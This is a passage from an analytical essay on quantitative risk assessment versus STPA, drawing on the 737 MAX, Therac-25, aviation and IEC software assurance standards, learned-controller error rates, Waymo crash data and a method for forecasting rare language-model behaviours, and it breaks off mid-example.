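Leveson also describes a new naval vessel whose positioning system relied heavily on software. Its owners used the official risk assessment and ignored the STPA, and within two months the vessel collided with a nuclear submarine. She says the cause "sounds like" a scenario that STPA had identified. But she does not give the official estimate or describe the scenario, so readers cannot tell whether a low number misled the owners or whether they would have ignored the STPA anyway. She calls her evidence anecdotal, and she invented STPA. The two cases fit her argument but add little to the evidence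 from accidents that independent boards have investigated.

### Pilots as a safeguard on the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had a software function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single sensor. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and all 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in very similar circumstances, killing 157.

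The fullest account of the estimates is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. Boeing had relied on pilots to recognise and correct an unwanted activation of MCAS, the aircraft's automated flight-control software, in time. But its engineers had known since at least 2012 that a Boeing test pilot had taken about ten seconds to respond in a simulator, too long to save a real aircraft. The committee found no evidence that Boeing told its customers or the FAA about this test.

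In December 2018, Boeing gave the FAA a review of how it had assessed MCAS. Engineers had not simulated the loss of one sensor followed by a false reading from the other, because they considered the combination "extremely improbable". In aviation, that generally means less than once in a billion flight hours. The engineers had also treated repeated activations as no worse than a single one, and had not redone their failure analysis after changing MCAS during flight tests.

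Leveson warns against the habit of skipping a simulation because an event seems improbable. But the Lion Air crash began with a false reading from one sensor, not with that combination. Boeing's engineers had identified false sensor readings as a possible failure but left them out of their analysis of single and multiple failures on "engineering judgment". The review doesn't give a probability as the reason. The reliance on pilots also rested on a judgement about how people would behave. A requirement to state how often crews would fail might have led someone to ask about the test pilot.

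### Fifteen more crashes

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to respond. It then estimated the remaining risk with its Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM), a procedure for deciding whether a known problem makes an aircraft unsafe and what to do about it. The analysis, ready on 3 December 2018, projected 15.4 fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if nobody corrected MCAS. The House committee puts the projected deaths at more than 2,900.

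The FAA assumed an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft. The House committee gives the fleet's lifetime as 30 years, while Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives it as about 45, so the 15 projected crashes amount to one every two or three years. According to FlightGlobal, the FAA also assumed that 1 per cent of crews would fail to follow the directive successfully.

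The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, which the agency expected by July 2019. By the second crash, Boeing had delivered nearly 150 more of the aircraft, bringing the fleet to 387. Aerospace America reports that Steve Dickson, who headed the FAA during a December 2019 congressional hearing, defended the decision by saying the agency had believed the directive was sufficient. However, the projection had already taken the directive into account.

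The same projection is much less alarming for the near future. If each of the 4,800 aircraft flies for 30 years, it means one fatal accident for roughly every 9,400 years of flying by a single aircraft. With 387 aircraft in service, the chance of a crash would be about 1 per cent in the 14 weeks between the analysis and the Ethiopian crash, and just under 3 per cent by the end of July. An official who looked only at the months before the repair could have thought the risk small, although a 3 per cent chance of losing an airliner to a known defect is hard to defend.

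The second crash suggests that the projection was too low. If 10 per cent of crews failed to respond correctly, instead of 1 per cent, the projection would rise to about 154 accidents, and the chance of a crash in those 14 weeks to about 10 per cent. One crash cannot establish the true rate, but it is nearly ten times as probable with the higher failure rate. The House committee also thought the FAA had been far too optimistic about crews, given how Boeing's test pilot had fared.

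So the estimate was probably too low, but it was still the clearest warning the FAA had. Peter DeFazio, the committee's chairman, said that similar analyses of other aircraft had predicted ten or fewer fatal accidents, and asked why the FAA had not grounded the MAX at once.

A review board in the FAA's Seattle office saw the analysis on 11 December, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not find out which senior officials knew of it. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the committee's staff that he was not familiar with the details. DeFazio recalled that Bahrami and other officials described the Lion Air crash as a "one-off" when they briefed him in February 2019. That judgement, which included no number, was more reassuring than the agency's own calculation.

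Congress later asked the National Academies to review the FAA's method. The resulting *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) recommends ways to strengthen it. The report makes 13 recommendations, and the FAA declined to discuss the 2018 analysis with the reviewers, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*.

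### Which fault did the damage

The table sorts the estimates by fault. It leaves out the military assessments, because Leveson's account does not give enough detail.

| Estimate | Was the number wrong? | What was missing? | How did people use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 fault tree, 1983 | Unknown for hardware faults | Programming errors | Unknown |
| Therac-25 after the switch changes, 1985 | Unsupported | Programming errors | Hospital staff ruled out a fault in the machine |
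| 787 cells venting | Yes, by a factor of more than 100 | Fire spreading from one cell | Reviewers accepted it for a new use |
| Two sensor faults on the 737 MAX | Unknown | Slow responses by pilots | Engineers skipped a simulation |
| Further 737 MAX crashes | Probably too low | Nothing known | The FAA let flights continue |

Four of the five estimates came from analyses that left out an important scenario, which supports Leveson and Thomas's view that engineers should look for causes before they calculate anything. Only the 787 figure is clearly wrong on the evidence of the accidents, and its analysis left out the way an overheated cell could lead to a fire. STPA's questions about badly timed commands and missing information are natural to ask about the Therac-25 and MCAS. But this is easy to say after an accident, and an STPA team could have made the same assumption about the battery as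 Boeing did.

The cases give less support to the idea that the engineers should have produced no numbers. AECL, Boeing and the FAA also gave reassurances in words, and these were as mistaken as their figures. A number did make a difference at Yakima, where the physicist treated a factor of 100,000 as a reason to stop looking, partly because AECL had presented an estimate about one set of switches as an improvement in the safety of the whole machine.

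Risk estimates can also lead engineers to make a design worse. The safety consultant Miller (2018) gives an example from oil and gas plants in *Quantifying Risk and How It All Goes Wrong*. Analysts often estimate the risk of a major leak by counting items of equipment, including flanges, the bolted joints between pipes. Most recorded leaks are small and come from worn seals and similar causes, while major accidents tend to come from causes like overpressure or maintenance mistakes. Some designers have replaced flanges with welded joints to reduce the calculated risk. Miller thinks this makes a plant less safe, because flanges help staff isolate and inspect equipment.

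He does not name the plants or connect the practice to an accident, but it could plausibly cause harm, because a team with no calculation would have had no reason to remove the flanges. Miller also objects to using poor estimates to compare safety measures. If two risks are both overestimated by a factor of ten, their order stays the same, but the apparent benefit of reducing either is ten times too large.

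### Several teams, one plant

A better test of such estimates is to give several teams the same system and compare their answers. In *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*, Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014) review three sets of these exercises, including the benchmark associated with Denmark's Risø laboratory, in which several teams assessed one chemical plant. The teams could choose their own methods but used the same source data to estimate the likelihood of civilian deaths from a gas release. Their answers often differed by more than a factor of 1,000, and sometimes by up to a factor of a million.

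If two teams' estimates differ by a factor of 1,000, at least one must be wrong by a factor of about 32 or more, and if they differ by a factor of a million, by a factor of 1,000 or more. Some of the spread may come from the teams' freedom to choose a method. But a plant owner usually hires only one team, so the owner cannot tell whether another would have given a very different answer.

Such errors matter most when an estimate has to fall below a limit. Rae and colleagues cite a US assessment of five nuclear reactors in which the estimates for two were a tenth of the regulator's target. That margin is useful only if the estimates are accurate to within a factor of ten. The teams in the benchmark exercises often disagreed by far more, even though they were analysing a familiar kind of accident. Estimates for STPA's findings often rely on opinions about software and operators, so there is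 little reason to expect closer agreement.

On this evidence, Rae and colleagues reject the claim that quantitative risk assessments are accurate enough to compare a system's total risk with a limit. They still believe that a good assessment probably helps people design safer systems, by making them set priorities or notice what they do not know. But they found no controlled test of whether it does this better than an assessment without numbers, and that comparison is needed to settle whether a bad estimate is worse than no estimate.

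They also point out that many of the same flaws affect assessments without numbers. Their list, compiled from research, published reviews and their own experience, includes leaving out software or human behaviour, trusting safeguards too much, and using old data without checking that it applies. All three appear in the accident cases. AECL's fault tree left out programming errors, and removing its probabilities would not have corrected that omission.

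The list is in order of seriousness. The worst flaws are failures to record what the analysts did, because a competent engineer can allow for a weakness only if it is known. By this standard, AECL's two unexplained figures were worse than the FAA's projection, since the FAA stated its assumption about crews openly enough for the House committee to challenge it.

### The estimates that held

Like Leveson's experience of investigating accidents, these cases can show how estimates go wrong but not how often, because people rarely write reports about estimates that turn out to be right.

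Even perfect estimates would sometimes look badly wrong. Suppose that 1,000 aircraft systems each fail on average once in 10 million flight hours, as their engineers predicted, and that each has been in use for 50,000 hours. Together they have run for 50 million hours, so about five failures are likely. An investigator who looked only at one of the systems that failed would see a failure within 50,000 hours and might conclude that the engineers were wrong by a factor of 200.

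Selection does not explain the 787 battery failures, because the chance that any of the 1,000 systems would fail twice within 50,000 hours is only about 1 in 80. The investigators also found independent reasons to distrust the estimate, including the missing comparison with industrial use. The case against the Therac-25 estimate also rests on more than the number of accidents, because AECL's own documents show that its analysis left out programming errors.

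Counting the systems that had no accidents would not be enough to correct for selection. Rae and colleagues note that if analysts expect one accident in a million years, 40 years without one is almost no evidence that they were right. The chance of 40 safe years would be 99.996 per cent if they were right, and still 99.6 per cent if the true rate were 100 times higher.

Researchers could learn more from events that happen often enough to count, such as venting cells, failed sensors or slow responses in a simulator. They would need to collect the estimates before anyone knew the results and include every system, whether or not it later had an accident. Rae and colleagues found only a few studies that compare estimates with outcomes, and these typically covered failures within a larger system, such as a nuclear plant or the Space Shuttle. The FAA's analyses of other aircraft could provide another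 test if the agency published each projection with its assumptions and later recorded how many crews responded correctly.

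## How safety rules treat design flaws, with and without numbers

Regulators have to decide whether to approve an aircraft or a reactor before it has an accident record. Some engineers think the decision needs a probability, however uncertain. Leveson and Thomas think engineers don't need one, at least for software and people. Current rules mostly set numerical limits for hardware failures and deal with design flaws in other ways.

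### Whether a decision needs a number

Youngblood and Dezfuli, of Idaho National Laboratory and NASA, give several reasons for setting numerical risk targets. A target specifies how much risk a kind of mission justifies. Designers can use it to judge how strong their evidence has to be and when they can stop giving up performance for more safety. A team can also work backwards from the target to determine how reliable each subsystem must be, then choose the most practical way to achieve that reliability. If money is short, the team can use a model with probabilities to set defensible spending priorities.

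They also object to planning for the worst case, which can make engineers add more margin than a system needs and overlook problems that arise only in milder conditions. This criticism only partly applies to STPA, because its analysts assume that safeguards may fail but examine many scenarios, including ordinary ones.

Youngblood and Dezfuli do not think a numerical risk target can settle whether a system is safe. A few trials cannot prove that a risk is very low, and they consider it too simplistic to merely compare an estimate with a limit. They add that analysts tend to put less effort into a model once its result looks good enough, which is close to Leveson's complaint.

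The systems-theoretic reply is to fix what can be fixed, constrain the design, and monitor the assumptions behind it. For the tank, the designers could fit a position sensor, prohibit the software from reporting a command as a position, and periodically check that emergencies are no more frequent than expected. None of this requires a failure probability. But the owner has to stop adding safeguards at some point and accept the remaining risk.

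A rough probability is often enough for that choice. Suppose a position sensor costs $2,000, an explosion would cost $20 million, and the tank will have four emergencies in its lifetime. Valve 1 sticks in 1 emergency in 1,000. If the software has the false-report flaw and the operator always believes the report, the expected loss is 4 × 0.001 × $20 million, or $80,000. On cost alone, the sensor is worth buying if the owner's degree of belief in the flaw is above 2,000 ÷ 80,000, or 0.025. It is therefore worth buying whether an engineer's degree of belief is 0.05 or 0.5.

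If the sensor cost $20,000, the threshold would be 0.25 and the engineers would disagree about whether to buy it. The sensible next step would be to pay someone to read the code.

### Aviation's limits

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) is the current American guidance on showing that an airliner's systems are safe enough. It sorts "failure conditions" into classes by their effect on the aircraft and the people aboard, and limits how often a condition in each class should occur. A major condition, which significantly reduces safety margins, should occur no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. The limit is about once in 10 million hours for a hazardous condition and about once in a billion for a catastrophic one, which would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft.

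The rules also require that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. The FAA adds that a calculation alone is generally not enough to show that a catastrophic condition is extremely improbable, and that meeting the numerical limit is not enough if experience indicates that the condition can occur.

The figure of one in a billion goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one in a million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That gave a limit of one in 10 million flight hours for all system-related accidents. Checking the total was impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided the limit equally among them, which gave each a limit of one in a billion flight hours.

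*New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) gives another derivation. A hundred aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulate about 10 million hours. With 100 catastrophic conditions, each exactly at the limit, one catastrophe would be expected in the fleet's lifetime. Manufacturers now build some types in the thousands, and about 50 catastrophes would be expected in a fleet of 5,000 used in the same way.

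The FAA has kept the figures because aircraft designed with them, and with the rules without numbers, have been acceptably safe in service. The limit therefore rests more on that service record than on the original arithmetic. The FAA does not treat the figures as goals for the accident rate.

### Errors that do not count as failures

The FAA applies these probabilities only to causes it calls "statistically controllable". It defines a failure as an occurrence that stops a part from working as intended. An error is a mistake by the crew or maintenance staff, or in requirements, design or implementation. Errors can cause failures but are not failures themselves. The FAA routinely uses fault trees, yet its distinction is close to the one Leveson and Thomas draw.

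Engineers can find design errors in simple systems by inspection and exhaustive testing. In complex systems, they may be unable to list every state or run every test. The FAA then accepts "development assurance", planned work that gives adequate confidence that people have found and corrected the errors. The worse the possible effect on the aircraft, the more rigorous this work must be.

For software, the usual guide to this work is DO-178C, which the industry body RTCA published in 2011. It has five levels, from A for software that could contribute to a catastrophe to E for software with no effect on safety. Its 1992 predecessor, DO-178B, was very similar at its core. Rushby counts 66 objectives in DO-178B at level A, 65 at B, 57 at C and 28 at D. They cover work such as reviews, tests and tracing each requirement to the code, and people independent of the developers must carry out some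 of this work.

Apart from the demands for independence, Levels A and B differ by a single objective, while the tolerated rates of the corresponding failure conditions differ by a factor of 100, so nobody could derive one difference from the other. DO-178C states that developing software to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate" (quoted in Daniels and Tudor, 2022, *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*). The committee behind DO-178C also declined to give guidance on methods that predict reliability from measurements of the development process, because it had no confidence in their results.

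The FAA treats human error similarly. It does not currently consider it feasible to calculate the probability that a crew or mechanic will make a mistake. Instead, the manufacturer must verify that the system gives a warning, that the crew will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to act in time. Specialists may have to confirm this in a simulator. If these checks succeed, the analysis may assume that the crew will respond correctly. If not, the manufacturer must change the task or the system.

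At the tank, the first of these checks should expose the false report, because the check covers the logic behind each indication. But an action that passes these checks is counted in the calculation as if people always perform it. Boeing's reliance on pilots to correct MCAS shows how much can depend on that assumption. Congress passed a law in 2020 in response to the 737 MAX crashes. Following that law, the current guidance emphasises that manufacturers must document how long pilots take to respond.

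### Turning a level into a failure rate

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems across industries. It has four safety integrity levels, each with a range of tolerable failure rates. Engineers calculate the rate of random hardware failures, but they address design faults by using development techniques that become more demanding at higher levels.

An optional annex also gives a statistical method for software that already has a history of use. If a program fails with probability p on each demand, and the demands are independent, the chance that it survives n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5 per cent when n is about 3 ÷ p, so that number of demands without a failure supports, with 95 per cent confidence, the claim that the failure probability is no higher than p. For the highest level, the annex requires 300,000 demands without a failure or, for software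 that runs continuously, 3 billion hours without one. That is equivalent to running 10,000 copies for about 34 years.

Daniels and Tudor reject the assumption that each run has the same chance of success. They imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If it had been started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for about 35,000 hours without a failure and then failed on 29 February 2020. Under the annex's rule, those failure-free hours would support a claim of less than one failure in 11,000 hours.

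A Bayesian could correctly answer that the test period did not represent real use, since it contained no leap day. But the tester would notice this gap only if they already suspected that dates matter. Daniels and Tudor accept that the assumption may hold for a simple interlock that keeps no memory of earlier runs. Some protection software comes close to this, but most software does not.

People also infer a failure rate directly from the level. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) matches levels from several industries to approximate hourly failure rates, and puts the highest level for cars at one failure in 100 million hours. Such a table is useful as a list of targets, but it is not evidence that software developed to a level meets the target. The passage Daniels and Tudor quote rules out that inference for aircraft.

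An American nuclear project nevertheless based the probability of software failure on a safety integrity level. Rolland and Schneider (2022), in *Lessons Learned in PRA Modeling of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems*, describe the project's digital sequencer, which starts a plant's emergency diesel generator and connects equipment to it in the right order. They represented all the sequencer's software by one event that disables the whole system, and they believe the overall approach is conservative. Assuming that any software failure disables everything is cautious, but the probability depends on whether the developers achieved what the level calls for.

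Failure records could not easily settle the matter. Rolland and Schneider point out that staff may replace a part, restart the system and record a hardware failure, even though the problem was a software fault that the restart cleared.

US nuclear regulators have not settled on one approach. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2021) explain in *Integrated Risk Assessment of Digital I&C Safety Systems for Nuclear Power Plants* that NRC policy encourages using risk information wherever methods and data support it. But engineers traditionally assess shared software failures without probabilities, by asking whether the plant has enough different kinds of protection to cope. NRC principles from 2018 also allow a more realistic analysis of such a failure. Zhang and colleagues find no agreed method for modelling software reliability. British regulators, by contrast, accepted a claimed reliability figure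 for the software at Sizewell B.

### Control categories in place of probability

The US Department of Defense uses a risk matrix for most hazards but makes an exception for software. It says the failure probability of a single software function is "difficult at best" to determine and cannot be estimated from historical data, because most software is written for one application. Engineers instead assess software by combining the severity of the possible mishap with the amount of control the software has.

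Software falls into one of five control categories. In the first, the software acts alone and nobody has time to intervene safely. In the second, an independent safeguard has time to act, or the software displays information that an operator must act on at once. In the third, there are several independent safeguards. The fourth covers software that only influences decisions, and the fifth covers software that has no effect on safety. The category and the severity together determine a "level of rigor", which is a minimum set of analyses and tests.

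The tank's software displays information that the operator needs immediately, so it belongs in the second category. Since an explosion would be catastrophic, the developers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and test the software in depth. An engineer who thought the tank had enough independent safeguards might choose the third category, which would remove the duty to analyse the code. The false report undermines that independence, so the engineer needs something like STPA to choose the right category.

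If the developers skip the required work, the project records a risk level based on the category and severity, so nobody has to invent a probability. For the tank's software, that level would be High. The programme manager must then either pay for the work or ask for formal acceptance of a High risk.

On her slide about the military standard, Leveson calls its risk assessment "impossible" and its level of rigour for software "meaningless". She notes that the 2012 edition replaced special hazard analyses for software with the level of rigour, and she recommends using STPA for the standard's other tasks. Her criticism is strongest where the extra work consists only of checking a program against its specification. But the Department of Defense also calls for analysis of the requirements at the three highest levels of rigour, and considers hazard analysis essential alongside the prescribed tasks.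 "Meaningless" is too strong a word for the prescribed tasks combined with these analyses, although the standard doesn't specify how well the analysis must be done.

ISO 21448 is a separate standard for road vehicles that covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. These hazards can come from "functional insufficiencies", such as a camera system's inability to recognise a pedestrian in some conditions even when it works as designed. The manufacturer has to look for the situations that cause trouble, improve the design, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The argument includes validation targets, such as an amount of driving without a certain kind of event. By the same arithmetic as in IEC 61508, demonstrating a rate below one event in 10 million hours would take about 30 million hours of representative driving without an event.

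ISO 21448 thus allows a design limitation to be given a number, which the aviation rules avoid. The number is how often the vehicle meets situations it cannot handle, not the probability that the limitation exists.

| Rules | What they quantify | How they treat design flaws | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil aviation | Failure conditions, as far as their causes are statistically controllable | More assurance work for worse consequences | Complex systems cannot be tested exhaustively |
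| IEC 61508 | Random hardware failures, and software with enough history | Stricter development techniques at higher levels | Very low software failure rates are hard to demonstrate |
| US nuclear | Plant risk, sometimes including software | Different kinds of protection | No agreed method for software reliability |
| US military | Mishaps, by data or judgement | Tasks set by severity and degree of control | Past software says little about new software |
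| ISO 21448 | Targets for remaining risk | Search for hazardous situations, then redesign | Harm can occur without any failure |

### Whether assurance levels prevent accidents

The safety record of airliners is the best evidence for assurance levels. Daniels and Tudor count more than 27,000 commercial jets in service and nearly 30 years of experience with DO-178B and its successor. In that time, no airliner has been destroyed in passenger service because software developed under these standards failed to meet its requirements.

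But several aircraft were destroyed in accidents where the software met its requirements. At Warsaw in 1993, an Airbus A320 ran off the runway after its ground spoilers and thrust reversers came on late, because the software's requirements called for both main landing gear legs to register the aircraft's weight first. Another A320 overran at São Paulo in 2007 after the pilot pulled back only one of the two thrust levers, when the requirements called for both. Daniels and Tudor put the two 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, in the same group. By their measure, the MCAS software counts as a success for DO-178B.

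They conclude, as Leveson does, that requirements are the weak link, which supports using STPA alongside assurance levels.

Even the good part of the record does not show what the levels contribute. Rushby thinks the software guidelines work, but he lists other possible reasons for the record: investigators study every accident thoroughly, designs change slowly, and a few experienced companies with a strong safety culture do most of the development work. Pilots also rescue aircraft from faulty automation. Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, mentions a Boeing 777 that went out of control after a unit supplying flight data failed. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and landed normally.

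Comparing the levels with one another would be more informative, but Daniels found no public data on defect rates at each level. The closest evidence comes from automated code checks on software for the C-130J military transport, which found no significant difference between levels A and B. This is not very surprising, since the two levels have nearly the same objectives, and it doesn't show whether level A software is much safer than level D software.

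Counting accidents is unlikely to settle the question. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby (2014) points out that critical software should be so good that nobody expects to find faults after development or see failures in use, so researchers cannot judge a standard by how much it reduces either. He proposes testing a theory of how the standard creates confidence. NASA researchers have done some of the groundwork in a report for the FAA by writing out the argument that DO-178C leaves implicit. Daniels explains that this matters in practice because if nobody knows which activities make software safe, a company trying to save money could drop them.

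He suggests an experiment on existing open-source software. One team would check it to level D, while another would check it to level C and then do the extra work for B and A. Counting the defects found at each stage would show how many more the extra work finds. The experiment would not show whether checking to these levels catches unsafe requirements, unless the researchers planted some.

Planting errors is feasible. Daniels and Tudor describe a 2018 trial at the University of Warwick in which the organisers put 48 errors into the requirements and designs of six car functions. Human reviewers and two software tools each found all 48, so the trial compared their speed rather than their thoroughness. One tool, made by Tudor's company, was the fastest and also found an error that nobody had planted. A harder trial could leave out a necessary requirement, as happened with the Mars Polar Lander,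 and compare how often STPA teams and teams following each assurance level notice.

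## What the measured error rates of learned controllers show

The checks behind an assurance level aim to leave no errors in the software. Nobody expects a learned controller, such as the network that reads the pressure dial on Leveson's tank, to be free of errors. Its developers measure its error rate by testing it on examples left out of its training. If it misreads 12 of 10,000 photographs of the dial, the rate is 0.12 per cent.

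Software errors can have a probability, at least in learned controllers, where the error rate has been measured. Leveson and Thomas's claim that they have none is therefore wrong for these controllers. The dial-reading network always gives the same answer for the same photograph, but nobody can predict which new photographs it will misread. The share it misreads stays steady as long as the mix of photographs does, so its errors fit the STPA handbook's definition of stochastic.

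Language models fit the definition even better. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word and, in normal use, picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same request can therefore produce a safe command one time and an unsafe command the next.

A systems theorist can reply that the error rate is a property of the network and its surroundings together, which is true of any program. But an engineer can measure the network's rate by counting errors without understanding them, whereas working out how often the tank's false report occurs requires knowing about the flaw and its trigger. The network's rate is therefore easier to get, but harder to apply to another plant, because counting errors does not identify their causes.

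Leveson and Thomas's claim that nobody can estimate such a probability accurately is better supported, but only for some errors. Testing can measure common errors well, but it can hardly ever confirm that a fatal error is as rare as aviation rules require. Leveson and Thomas also claim that the estimates do harm. Error rates can't settle that, because it depends on how people use the estimates.

### One network, several error rates

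An error rate is a frequency over an operating profile, so it changes when the mix of situations changes. Suppose the network misreads 0.1 per cent of photographs in ordinary light and 20 per cent in strong glare. Its overall rate depends on how common glare is:

| Share of photographs with glare | Overall error rate | Share of errors that occur in glare |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.12% | 17% |
| 1% | 0.30% | 67% |
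| 5% | 1.1% | 91% |

The network is the same in every row. An error rate of 0.12 per cent measured at a shaded plant would be correct there, but nine times too low for a plant where the afternoon sun falls on the dial.

The engineer can avoid this mistake by measuring the error rate in each condition separately, then weighting each rate by how often that condition occurs at the new plant. An ordinary sample is poorly suited to this because it may include too few photographs with glare. At the shaded plant, 10,000 photographs would include only about ten. If the network misread two of them, its error rate in glare could plausibly be from 2.5 to 56 per cent. If it misread 200 out of 1,000 photographs selected for glare, the plausible range would narrow to about 18 to 23 per cent.

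But somebody first has to suspect that glare matters. STPA helps because it has analysts look for ways the feedback to a controller could go wrong. They might also list condensation on the lens, or a replacement dial with a different scale. For a camera pointed at one dial, such a list could be nearly complete. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) doubt that anyone can write a nearly complete list for a language model. Classical PRA assumes that analysts can broadly identify in advance the ways a system may fail, and they consider this assumption a poor fit for models that work in open-ended environments.

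### From an error to an unsafe control action

The probability of an error is not yet the probability of an unsafe control action, because an unsafe control action includes its context. At the tank, the dangerous error is to read the pressure as normal when it is too high:

P(dangerous misreading) = P(pressure too high) × P(read as normal, given that it is too high)

Suppose the pressure is too high in 1 photograph in 10,000. An engineer who assumed that the network misreads these photographs at its overall error rate of 0.12 per cent would expect 1.2 dangerous misreadings in 10 million photographs. But the tank seldom reaches high pressure, so the training data probably contained few examples of it, and the network may read such dials badly. If it misreads 20 per cent of them as normal, there would be 200 dangerous misreadings in 10 million photographs, about 170 times as many.

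The overall rate can also overstate how dangerous a network is. Many errors are too small to matter. Others go in the opposite direction, making a normal pressure look high, so the operator opens a valve unnecessarily. That could also be unsafe, but it is a different unsafe control action and needs its own figure.

The calculation must also account for how long misreadings last. If the camera takes a photograph every second and the operator has a minute to act, one misreading does little harm. But photographs taken a second apart are nearly identical, so glare that causes one misreading will probably cause the next. A run of sixty is therefore much more likely than it would be if each misreading were an independent event with a probability of 20 per cent, when it would be practically impossible. The engineer should count episodes of high pressure in which the network fails for too long, instead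 of single photographs. Because consecutive frames are so similar, 100,000 frames of video from one afternoon also provide much less evidence than 100,000 independent tests.

Even then, the operator may have a second gauge, so an analyst who includes the network in a fault tree or Bayesian network still needs the probability that the operator relies on the camera.

### How many tests a rate requires

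The statistical rule in IEC 61508 also applies to learned controllers. A tester who sees no errors in n independent trials can say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below about 3/n. For the tank, 3,000 episodes of high pressure without an error would put the rate below about 1 in 1,000 with the same confidence. One error would raise that bound to about 4.7/n, or 1.6 in 1,000.

Showing by testing that a system meets aviation's limit of one catastrophe in a billion hours would take about 3 billion hours without a failure. Two papers made this problem well known in 1993. One was *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA. They also rejected a popular workaround, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and engineers multiply the versions' failure probabilities. Showing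 that the versions fail independently would take as much testing as measuring the whole system.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Suppose someone begins with no reason to favour one failure rate over another, and the system then runs for t hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another s hours is

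P(no failure in the next s hours) = t ÷ (t + s)

The system therefore has an even chance of lasting as long again as it already has. Strong evidence from other sources can improve this estimate, and conservative Bayesian inference is one way to use that evidence. But Littlewood and Strigini did not think the available evidence about a program's development could improve it by a factor of many thousands.

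Both papers support the claim that nobody can estimate a very low failure rate, though neither denies that such a rate exists. If a network errs on 1 photograph in 1,000, its error rate is easy to measure because errors are frequent enough to count. If developers improve the network enough to trust it alone with a dangerous task, they can no longer confirm its error rate by testing.

Software that many people use can accumulate operating hours much faster than an aircraft. If 100 million people each used a system for an hour a week, their total use would reach 3 billion hours in 30 weeks. But the developers would have to recognise every serious failure, and the users would bear the risk while the evidence accumulated. Carmakers are less likely to miss a serious failure, because a crash is easy to notice.

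### Driverless cars

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention* by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, compares the cars' crash rates up to January 2025 with those of human drivers. The human rates came from crash records and mileage for the same areas, and the researchers adjusted them to reflect the streets where Waymo drove.

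The cars had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers did, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 87 to 99 per cent. They had 85 per cent fewer crashes of all types that caused a suspected serious injury or a death, but the interval was much wider, from 39 to 99 per cent, because such crashes are rare. None of the 11 types of crash was significantly more common than with human drivers.

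The company's own employees wrote the study, but it counts real crashes over a stated distance, and even the lower bound of the wider interval represents a large improvement. This is good evidence that engineers can estimate how often a system with learned components causes harm, as long as the harm is common enough to count.

Deaths are too rare to measure reliably over 56.7 million miles. The US has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so average driving over that distance would lead to about 0.7 deaths, and an average human driver would have about a 50 per cent chance of completing it without one. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they were no worse than people. A fleet of 100 cars driving day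 and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to do this. One death on the way would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

Waymo's fleet is much larger than that and has driven much further since the study. For now, the fall in serious injuries is a reason to expect fewer deaths, provided that deaths make up a similar share of severe crashes for both kinds of driver. They may not, because Miller's point that small leaks and major accidents at oil and gas plants tend to have different causes could also apply to cars.

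Waymo has also expanded beyond the city streets covered by the study. In November 2025 it began taking passengers on freeways, where crashes happen at higher speeds, so the earlier rates cannot be assumed to apply to its current service.

An overall crash rate is also of little use for estimating how often any one unsafe control action occurs. The study counts crashes regardless of who caused them, and many mistakes by the car cause no crash. In late 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses 19 times. At least five of these violations came after Waymo had changed its software to prevent them, and the company issued a recall that December. An STPA analyst would list "the car passes a bus while children are getting off" as an unsafe control action. Waymo's engineers presumably knew about school buses already, but they learned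 from a count of violations that their control was not working.

### Forecasting behaviour that tests do not show

The 3/n bound treats every trial as a pass or a failure. With a language model, researchers can also measure how close the model came to failing. In 2025, Erik Jones, Meg Tong and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, used this information in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*.

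The researchers begin with the probability that a given request will produce the unwanted behaviour. If the behaviour is a specific piece of text, they can calculate this by multiplying the probabilities the model gives to each successive word, so they can measure a one-in-a-billion probability without making a billion attempts. For broader behaviours, they estimate the probability by repeating the request many times. Almost all requests have a tiny probability of producing the behaviour, but a few are much riskier. As the number of requests grows, the highest probability among them rises in a regular way. The researchers fit a curve to the riskiest requests in a small sample and extend it to larger numbers of requests, much as engineers use records of past floods to estimate the worst flood in a century.

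An invented example shows the form of the curve. Write each probability as a power of ten, and suppose that every tenfold increase in requests reduces the exponent by a third:

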